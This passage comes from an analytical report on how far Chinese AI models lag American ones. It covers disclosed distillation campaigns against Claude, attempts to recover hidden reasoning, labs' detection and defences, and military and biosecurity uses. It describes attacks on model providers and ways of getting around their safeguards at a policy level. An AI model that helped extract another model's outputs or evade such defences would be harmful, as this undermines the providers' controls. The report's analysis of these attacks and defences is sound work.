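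Efficiency gains also narrow the gap only if the leader can't use them. Chinese developers publish many of their methods along with their models, so American companies can copy them. Kimi K3's price doesn't suggest a fourfold advantage either. In tests by Artificial Analysis, it cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Price is only a rough guide to the compute needed to run a model, and an even rougher guide to the compute needed to train it.

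Followers can also save compute by copying the leader's methods. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its announcement, despite limited public information. Epoch AI thinks such copying is too slow to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Epoch AI considers training on the leader's outputs a more promising explanation, because it can cut the compute needed several-fold and helps the follower much more than the leader.

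## How much Chinese models gain from American ones

Chinese developers could be six months behind because they started later or have fewer chips. They would then keep advancing if American developers stopped, and could eventually overtake them. But if they stay close to the frontier by training on the outputs of American models, they would slow down soon after American developers did, even though the measured lag is the same.

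Hindustan Times compares a China that depends on American models to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to share the concern. In July 2026 he banned his AI staff from training on other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap, but that surpassing the leader would be difficult. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, according to a report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

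### How a follower saves work

ChinaTalk calls the overall effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. Distillation gets most of the attention. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send to a stronger model. The stronger model can also be used to generate training problems for the weaker one or grade its answers.

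A follower can also wait for prices to fall, as they do in the second-hand market for training examples that AI Proem's sources in Beijing described. According to ChinaTalk, practice environments (simulated tasks that models train on) also get much cheaper within months, and a follower can spend the savings elsewhere.

Methods spread through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and gossip. Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest route, because the thief would get the finished model without training anything.

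Even knowing that something is possible helps Chinese labs. A source familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under Heaven that the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek was then also considering nuclear fusion and air taxis, and ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet.

### What American companies have disclosed

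Most of the public evidence of distillation comes from Anthropic, which made its first large disclosure in February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports a second disclosure, made to US senators in June. *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (Exame, 2026) reports a third, made in September.

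| Disclosed | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| June | Alibaba | nearly 29 million | April–June |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12 million | 14 days in July |

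The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Hindustan Times reports more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. Alibaba would account for roughly five-sixths of those.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and technical data about the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had also harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google published similar evidence.

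Outsiders can't check these companies' records, and the companies have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation and uses the disclosures to argue for tighter chip controls. Still, Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the pattern, since three competitors have reported it too and the FBI and two other agencies have made the same accusation.

The Chinese side mostly disputes what distillation means or how much it matters. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. Several leading Chinese developers deny that it explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. China's embassy went further and called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded", according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). Hindustan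 Times found that few Chinese researchers consider the practice unethical, since American developers built their own models on internet data they got for free.

Some of these exchanges may not have been for training. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' questions to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. If this is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service may partly have been testing Claude. Evaluators who download the weights avoid this problem. According to Exame, Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for help with research on reinforcement learning and model design, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a count of training examples.

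The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company benefits. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges disclosed in February, but it made none of the Chinese models that set records on Epoch's index between January 2025 and July 2026. Alibaba already had the best Chinese model in May, when the larger campaign against Claude was only starting. The companies may also have used American models in ways that weren't detected, but these cases don't suggest that the company with the most data gets the best model.

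### DeepSeek's experiments with R1

DeepSeek has published better evidence of what distillation can transfer. It used R1, its own reasoning model, to produce 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. One small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, Hindustan Times reports. Epoch AI lists the results for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 after training on R1's outputs:

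| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

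Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. The 7B model kept 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH, but only about 70 per cent on the two harder tests.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for these GPQA scores several-fold, and the compute needed for MATH by a factor of hundreds or more. It guesses, with low confidence, that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold. It also cites Olmo 3, an American open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens.

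Distilling Claude or GPT probably produces smaller gains than these experiments did. DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, but American developers hide much of their models' reasoning. The Qwen models also started out much weaker than their teacher, whereas a leading Chinese model is already close to the American frontier and so gains less from each example.

### The estimate of 6.5 months

The Institute for Progress estimates, partly from the R1 experiments, that distillation makes up about 6.5 of the 13 months China would be behind based on compute alone. ChinaTalk adds those 6.5 months to the measured lag of six to seven months and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work.

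At the thirteenfold yearly growth in effective compute that the Institute's figures imply, a developer that needs only 1/*g* as much compute because of distillation gains:

$$\text{months gained} = 12 \times \frac{\ln g}{\ln 13}$$

| Compute saving from distillation (*g*) | Months gained | Predicted lag, starting from 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 | 9.8 months |
| 3 times | 5.1 | 7.9 months |
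| 4 times | 6.5 | 6.5 months |
| 6 times | 8.4 | 4.6 months |

A fourfold saving gives the Institute's result, which fits the measured lag well. But the evidence from R1 is too imprecise to rule out any row of this table, so the fit is only weak confirmation. The starting point is also uncertain, since the country-level estimate of a fivefold American compute advantage would explain the measured lag without distillation.

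Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. Anthropic has suggested that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible, but only if Washington also closes the loopholes in its chip controls. ChinaTalk suspects that 6.5 months understates the full effect of following, because it leaves out cheaper data and other channels. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who want Washington to sanction the accused companies, acknowledge in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that the size of the effect is unclear and disputed.

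The figure of 13 to 14 months also depends on what China would lose. The Institute roughly assumed, in estimating 13 months, that new American algorithms reach China immediately, so its estimate describes a China without the outputs of American models but with most American research.

It also assumes that Chinese developers would find no substitute for distillation. American companies pay experts in mathematics, medicine and other fields to write out solutions for their models to learn from. China has plenty of such experts, and its developers probably prefer distillation because it is cheaper and faster. Without it, they could hire more experts, so some of the extra lag would be temporary.

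The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the lag itself proves dependence, because a steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of distillation and release better than independent innovation. But a steady disadvantage in compute would also produce a steady lag, as would a fixed delay in buying training data.

### The limits of copying

The main reason to doubt the larger estimates is that much of a modern model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on its own. It attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. GRPO, a version of this method that DeepSeek invented, scores each attempt against the others in its group. If attempt *i* earns a reward *r*, its score *A* is:

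$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and solves a problem in one of four attempts. The successful attempt scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58, so training pushes the model towards what worked. If all four attempts fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them.

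Distillation, or training on a stronger model's worked solutions, can take a model from never solving a type of problem to solving it occasionally, and the model can then improve through practice. But its developer still needs its own chips to generate the attempts, along with good practice tasks and reliable ways to check the answers. A developer can also start without worked solutions, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. This worked, but it was less efficient and the model's reasoning was messier.

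Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, makes a similar case in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. He doesn't consider distillation crucial to Chinese post-training, and doubts that anyone can easily express its effect in months. Adding another model's outputs to a training programme is a research problem, and sometimes makes the model being trained worse. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's own attempts, which another model's attempts can't replace.

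Lambert wrote in February, when the known volumes were much smaller. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but the company's later campaign involved 80 times as many in two weeks. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange used in that estimate, Alibaba would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. Much of that may be repetitive, so the benefit need not have grown in proportion.

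Distillation and reinforcement learning also overlap more than this argument suggests. Anthropic says Chinese developers used Claude to grade answers, and that distillers also use it to create tens of thousands of practice tasks. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader during a live training run. But creating tasks doesn't require a live connection to Claude, and good tasks are among the hardest parts of reinforcement learning to get right. American models can therefore save a follower work even in reinforcement learning, which it has to run itself.

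### Chinese methods that spread west

GRPO is one of the clearest examples of Chinese research that Americans have adopted. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on it. GRPO saves compute by comparing each attempt with the group's average, whereas an older method trains a second model to predict how well each attempt should do.

DeepSeek also invented Multi-head Latent Attention. While a language model writes, it stores information about all the earlier text, and in long documents this can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version, so the same chip can handle longer texts or more users. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about their models to show whether they use either invention.

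Testifying to Congress in April, Chan argued that distillation doesn't fully explain China's progress and that American researchers recognise genuine Chinese innovations. ChinaTalk agrees that these innovations help American companies too, but says American innovations far outnumber them. The best-known Chinese innovations mostly make existing kinds of model cheaper, which is valuable but different from opening up a new direction, as OpenAI did with reasoning models. Liang warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it didn't move from imitation to originality.

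A distilled model can surpass the original if its developer adds good training of its own, particularly if the original is a few months old. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models built by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills. Lambert believes that Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

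### The defences and a test in 2027

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. They hide their models' full reasoning and use automated systems to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. It says early evidence shows that distillers collect 90 to 99 per cent less data, and it may give up 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 to under 1 per cent.

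These are the companies' own early figures, and Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects. Even a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, almost twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiments, though each would be less useful without the full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning protects coding less than mathematics, because a customer who asks for a program has to receive the program. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways round its safeguards.

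Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is already feeling the effects. But if the lag rises to nine months, as the magazine suggests, that would not settle the argument, because the lag on the ECI was about that long in early 2026, when distillation was widespread.

A decisive result will take longer, because Chinese models keep what they have already learned. The lag can't grow by more than a month each month, even if Chinese progress stops. If Chinese developers continued at half the American pace, the lag would take 13 months to grow by 6.5 months, which would be at about the end of 2027.

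A lag of a year or more on the ECI by then would support the Institute for Progress's view, while one of around seven months, with the defences still working, would support Lambert's. The tighter rules on renting chips could also widen the lag. But a shortage of chips should hurt most abilities, whereas losing Claude's outputs should do the most damage in coding and long tasks with software tools, which the distillers targeted.

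ByteDance provides another comparison because, if Zhang's ban has held, it gave up distillation several months before the defences began to affect its rivals. Zhang has acknowledged that the ban is causing ByteDance to fall behind. If distillation matters as much as the Institute thinks, then during 2027 Alibaba and DeepSeek should lose the advantage it gives them over ByteDance. But if distillers get round the defences and resume large-scale collection, a short lag at the end of the year won't show whether China could have managed without distillation.

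## Unreleased models, adoption and military use

Benchmarks cover only the models testers can access, and they measure capability, not adoption or military use. Leaving out unreleased American models makes China look closer than it is, though leaving out some Chinese models may have the opposite effect. Adoption and military use don't change the lag at the frontier, but they affect how much it matters.

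### Models that American developers hold back

Because release dates favour whichever side releases its models sooner, a lag counted from them needs a correction:

$$\text{true lag} = \text{release lag} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The newsletter's analyst therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would raise Epoch's average lag from seven months to nine. scaling01 guessed one month for the same effect.

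Of the two best-documented cases, one fits these estimates and the other exceeds them. If Chinese developers wait two weeks to release a model, Anthropic's six weeks of internal access to Mythos Preview add about one month to the lag, and the almost four months between o3's announcement and its release add about three and a half. The correction probably goes in the right direction, but its size is a guess, because two famous launches aren't a representative sample, OpenAI may have kept improving o3 before releasing it, and there is little public information on how long Chinese developers wait.

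China could also appear to catch up if American developers started holding their models longer before release. Suppose Chinese models are really nine months behind and their developers release them at once. If American developers hold their models for one month, the release lag is eight months. If they hold them for three, it falls to six, although the real gap is still nine.

The release lag is still the right measure for customers, and usually for hackers and armies, because they can't use a model that never leaves the company. The true lag matters more for predicting who will lead next, since developers use unreleased models in their own research. Chinese developers do this too. *Red Lines*, a CNAS study of the security risks of Chinese AI, cites MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model handled 30 to 50 per cent of its development workflow (Remler, 2026).

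### Closed Chinese models and state projects

The main CAISI and UK AISI evaluations of Chinese models have covered open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but not ByteDance's closed models or Alibaba's closed Max line. Other Western tests include no Chinese models. Remler points to a February 2026 evaluation of whether AI agents could help someone develop biological weapons, which covered only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Remler also complained in June that UK AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model, but the institute did so in its July tests.

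Closed models are harder to test because an evaluator has to send its tasks to the developer's servers, which risks exposing a private test. Remler adds that customers have no technical way to check that the model answering them is the one the company advertises.

The omission matters because closed models sometimes lead in China. ByteDance had the best Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max led China on the ECI from May until Kimi K3 overtook it in July. Qwen3.7-Max scored 2.7 points more than the previous Chinese leader, GLM-5.1, or about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Tests of open models alone could therefore have overstated China's lag by up to two months that spring.

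This blind spot could grow. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release. If Beijing did that, Western tests would start to miss China's best models, and the release lag would overstate how far behind China was.

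A secret state project could also be ahead of anything outsiders have tested, but there is little sign of one. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report that, to their knowledge, commercial developers rather than the government build China's most capable models. The two work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington and have analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. In many of these, the military asks for commercial models, which it would have less reason to do if it had a better model of its own. Public documents wouldn't reveal a secret project, but a large one would need many of China's scarce chips, and commercial developers would probably notice the loss.

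### What the adoption figures count

Chinese open models are popular by several measures. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, gives figures for prices and for derivatives, which are modified versions of a model published by other people. Remler reports on OpenRouter, a platform that gives startups access to many companies' models. Reporter Post's *China's Rapid AI Rise Sparks Security and Economic Concerns* repeats an estimate from the website War on the Rocks of China's share of global use.

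| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face | Over 100,000 (March 2026) | Published versions, whether or not anyone uses them |
| Most-used models on OpenRouter | Top three all Chinese (early 2026) | Use through one platform, not direct sales by developers |
| Chinese share of "global workloads" | 1% in late 2024, nearly 30% at the end of 2025 | Unclear |
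| Price per million tokens | Kimi K2.5 $1.20, GPT-5.2 $4.81 (January 2026) | A weighted average of input and output prices |

Qwen is also the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. This ranking leaves out the strongest American models, because nobody can download GPT or Claude. It is also a poor measure of Alibaba's best work. The Qwen3 family has 32 models, and a hobbyist's copy of the smallest, which can run on a phone, counts as much as a bank's copy of the largest.

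Token counts favour cheap models. Remler found price differences of up to 17 times on OpenRouter. At that extreme, the same money buys 17 times as many tokens from a Chinese model as from an American one.

The 30 per cent figure is weak evidence because it's unclear what counts as a workload. But a large share of use would be consistent with Chinese companies' small revenues. If Chinese models did 30 per cent of the work at a quarter of the American price, they would bring in about 11 per cent as much money as their American rivals. The leading Chinese companies actually bring in about a tenth as much as the leading American ones. Many people also run open models on their own machines, which earns the developer nothing.

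Price comparisons can also mislead. Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much per token as GPT-5.2 and had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. But Kimi K3 cost only about 10 per cent less than GPT-5.6 Sol per completed task, which is what a customer pays for. Low prices also don't prove that Chinese models are cheap to run. Luong reports that Beijing subsidises access to models, and that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half.

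Some use of Chinese models is missing from all these counts. Remler reports that the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have incorporated Z.ai's models, and that users found out when Chinese characters appeared in their code. Those programmers were customers of American companies but relied partly on Chinese AI.

### Does spread matter more than the frontier?

Luong thinks China may lead in AI without having the best model, because of two feedback loops. In the first, cheap open models attract users, whose adaptations help developers improve the models, which attracts more users. In the second, factories, warehouses and robots use the models and produce specialised data that American developers can't easily get. Chinese developers use this data to build better industrial models. Beijing encourages this by letting companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets. Limits on chips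 for training do little to stop the second loop, so China could stay half a year behind on benchmarks and still gain more from AI than the United States.

Qian objects that this kind of argument mixes up different contests. Sales, downloads and industrial use are effects of AI, and a country can do well in them without getting closer to the frontier. She also thinks people who make such claims often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and treat a few examples as representative.

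The evidence on industrial use fits her warning. Remler reports that more than 20 of China's central state-owned industrial companies, including the oil company Sinopec, began integrating DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release. BMW planned to start putting Qwen in its Chinese-made cars in 2026, and the robot maker Unitree has partnered with Alibaba and DeepSeek. These examples show that companies are keen to try the models, but not that they produce more as a result. Remler finds that the tools speed up separate tasks but don't yet run whole operations.

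One of Remler's stronger claims about industry is inconsistent with his own figures. He infers from scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, that leading Chinese models can handle about three-quarters of the tasks, but the scores he gives earlier are only about 50 per cent.

Chinese organisations can also be slow to adopt new models. An AI system for running telescopes, released in November 2025, still used R1, which was almost a year old. Remler takes this as a sign that Chinese scientists don't yet use the full AI capabilities available to them.

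Luong's second loop is also a prediction. Industrial data "may compound into advantages", in the paper's words, but nobody has shown that it has. Spreading AI through an economy also takes chips, because every request uses computing power. Z.ai said in early 2026 that it was "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference" (running models for users). Small models for factory cameras or robots need much less computing power, so the chip shortage should matter least in the industries Luong has in mind.

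Luong may still be right about who will benefit most from AI. An economy can gain a lot from models that are six months old if companies use them well. But that is a claim about growth and industrial power, so it is no reason to revise the estimated lag.

### What the Chinese military asks for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 drones or other aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to detect ships, create deepfakes or help officers make decisions. The PLA is particularly interested in decision aids because it doubts the judgement of its own officers.

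The number of requests overstates the military's use of AI because it includes requests for related technology such as virtual reality and data management. Most of the budgets were small, many deadlines were only three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were experiments. Some went beyond the planning stage, since CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. But a signed contract doesn't show that the product worked or that soldiers used it.

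In 2025 DeepSeek became a common name in these documents, though neither count cited here is complete. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters saw a dozen tenders that year indicating the use of DeepSeek's models and only one mentioning Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes dozens of procurement documents in six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek.

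McFaul and Bresnick describe some of the requests. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a training range for cyberattacks that could work with DeepSeek. In May a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, which are much smaller than the companies' best models. In August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, analysing flight paths and comparing images. The Jerusalem Post reported that Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products it had read about existed.

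Research papers give an even more dated picture. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers, some by military researchers. In one, members of a PLA unit used GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code. Because publication takes one to two years, most of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so they show only the minimum that the PLA can do now. Some of Cheung's endnotes seem to cite the wrong papers, so the details need checking.

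### From a released model to military use

The frontier lag would carry over to the battlefield only if both armed forces took equally long to put a new model into service. With a frontier lag of seven months, different delays give very different results, as these invented cases show:

| US military's delay | PLA's delay | China's position in fielded models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 18 months | 7 months behind |
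| 18 months | 6 months | 5 months ahead |
| 6 months | 18 months | 19 months behind |

Nobody outside the two armed forces knows the real delays. The PLA's short deadlines suggest it wants to move fast, but the US military already seems to use frontier models in combat. Remler cites reports that Claude helped with targeting in Iran in 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found that many Chinese defence experts thought the PLA was behind the US military in both developing and fielding AI, but they wrote between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT.

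China's lag in frontier AI limits what the PLA can field, because the PLA depends on commercial models. Foreign models could raise that limit, and Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry have already used some of them to build intelligence tools.

Most military uses are still well below the limit of what existing models can do. Remler thinks Chinese models are good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning but not for wider use. Large models need too much power to run on a weapon, and a connection to a distant data centre is too slow and too easy to jam. Commanders also have to connect the models to old software and learn when to trust them. A model six months newer solves none of these problems. Smaller versions of existing models may help more, since they can run on hardware armies already have.

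Remler concludes that Washington should worry less about China's rank and more about what Chinese models can do. Washington can become defeatist when its lead shrinks and complacent when it grows, though Chinese models may have become more dangerous in both cases. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was behind the American frontier in January 2025, but that did not make its knowledge less useful to someone trying to grow a virus. On a test of practical virology, it answered 38.6 per cent of the text-only questions correctly, while human experts averaged 22.6 per cent.

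The argument is strongest for surveillance, because a better American model does not help a Chinese citizen whom the police are watching. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because a longer American lead gives defenders more time to find and fix flaws in their software. Remler accepts that a wider gap would reduce some risks, and cyberattacks are probably one of them.

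## Who has misjudged the gap, and in which direction

Officials, investors and journalists often say how far behind China is before anyone has run many tests. Their claims can be checked later against ECI scores, which go back to January 2023. The strongest reactions followed DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, when many people concluded within days that the American lead was gone.

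### DeepSeek-R1 and the six million dollars

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The following week Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes how people were suddenly saying that China had caught up, and had done it for $6 million.

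The $6 million was the computing cost of training DeepSeek-V3, not R1, which is V3 with extra training in reasoning. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi complains that people compared the computing cost of one model with the entire budgets of companies like OpenAI.

A rough calculation shows what the figure can include:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations needed}}{\text{operations per chip-hour}} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

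Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, and rents for $2 an hour. The training run then takes about 2.4 million chip-hours and costs $4.7 million. So $6 million is believable for one run, but it does not cover salaries, data or the experiments that use most of an AI company's compute.

At the same prices, GPT-4 would have cost about $29 million to train and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about $37 million, though Epoch's compute figure for the Claude model is speculative. DeepSeek's run was therefore six to eight times cheaper. That is an impressive difference, but far smaller than the one suggested by comparing $6 million with an American company's whole budget.

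Other reasons for the excitement had little to do with how capable R1 was. DeepSeek's app was free and showed users the model's reasoning, which was a novelty. The company also released R1 as soon as it could, just before several American launches. And thezvi notes that because China had been much further behind, people assumed it would soon be ahead.

The fall in Nvidia's shares made little sense either. Anyone who wants to run R1 needs chips, and cheaper AI can increase use so much that total demand for chips rises.

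Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small model that scored slightly higher than R1, and by late March Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost 5 points ahead. China lagged by one to four months when R1 was released, depending on the counting rule. By 27 May, the day before DeepSeek updated R1, the lag had grown to between five and eight and a half months.

80,000 Hours calls the people who said China had caught up "only half right". R1 was close to the frontier, but they were wrong to expect the next model to be closer. By the stricter count, no leading Chinese model has been as close since.

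### Kimi K3 and the "erased" lead

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* based its headline mainly on Arena, where K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for general text, at a 40 per cent lower price. Google's shares fell by 4.4 per cent that day and Nvidia's by more than 2 per cent, according to thezvi. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

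Judges preferred K3's front-end coding work about 76 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 58 per cent for the two American models, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. But K3 ranked ninth on a combined leaderboard for text and writing.

The Axios article's own evidence doesn't support its headline. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it in June. A model that passed Opus 4.8 in July, but not Fable 5, was at least a month behind on that ranking. Moonshot itself said K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall, according to Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI*.

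thezvi first estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six. K3's ECI score fits that estimate, and the government cyber tests published a week after the model's release also showed a wide gap.

Some of the surprise came from K3's timing. China had not set a new record on the ECI since May, so its lag had grown to seven or eight months by the day before K3 came out. K3 cut that lag by about two and a half months. A sudden drop is normal after a long wait between records, though this one looked like a collapse of the American lead. As thezvi points out, K3's preliminary score was exactly on the trend line through earlier Chinese models.

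K3 was also the biggest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and thezvi thinks it will be a while before Moonshot can make another such jump in size.

By late November the mood had reversed. Tom's Hardware wrote of a "floundering frontier" in China and warned that the gap could reach nine months. The gap had changed much less than the headlines. 80,000 Hours put the lag in late 2026 at about six and a half months, only one or two months more than at K3's release.

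### Twelve estimates and the measured lag

The table compares public statements with the lag on the ECI when each was made. The ranges are based on Epoch's September 2026 scores and use the same two counts as the earlier table of Chinese models. The last row instead uses the figure from 80,000 Hours.

| Date | Source | Estimated lag | Lag on the ECI | How China looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Unnamed experts, cited by Chow | 3 years or more | No data yet | Too far behind |
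| January 2025 | Reactions to R1, described by 80,000 Hours | "Caught up" | 1–4 months | Too close |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3–6 months | 5–8 months | About right |
| Undated | David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, quoted by 80,000 Hours | 6–9 months | 6–7 months on average in 2025–26 | About right |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | "Effectively closed" | 7–9 months | Too close |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, on V4 Pro | 3–6 months | 5–7 months | About right |
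| May 2026 | CAISI, on V4 Pro | 8 months | 5–7 months | Slightly too far behind |
| Just before K3 | US AI leaders and policymakers, according to Axios | 6–12 months | 7–8 months | About right |
| July 2026 | Axios, on K3 | "Erased" | 4–5 months | Too close |
| July 2026 | thezvi, on K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | 4–5 months | About right |
| July 2026 | Chow, on K3 and a new Alibaba model | Weeks | About 5 months | Too close |
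| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 months | About 6.5 months | Too early to say |

The first estimate predates the ECI, but later scores show that it was badly wrong. If China had been three years behind when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and had stayed that far behind, it would have matched ChatGPT's model in late 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model Yi-34B matched it in November 2023, about a year after its release. Epoch's score for ChatGPT's model comes from later versions, so China may have matched the original sooner.

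Since 2025, people who estimated the gap in months have mostly been close. The large errors all understated the gap, and came from people who said it had closed or shrunk to weeks. If the true gap is a month or two longer because American companies hold back their best models, DeepSeek and Recorded Future also understated it somewhat, and CAISI's estimate looks better.

These twelve statements are a weak sample. Four date from July 2026 and none from 2023 or 2024, when the lag peaked at 14 months. The 2022 expert estimate comes from a 2026 article that doesn't name the experts. Some sources also rely on each other or on the ECI. People also remember the headline that America's lead was gone much better than a sensible article that said K3 was good but still months behind.

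Dated forecasts are better evidence because nobody can choose them after the result is known. For example, scaling01 forecast that China will match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and early March 2027.

### The case that the West underestimates China

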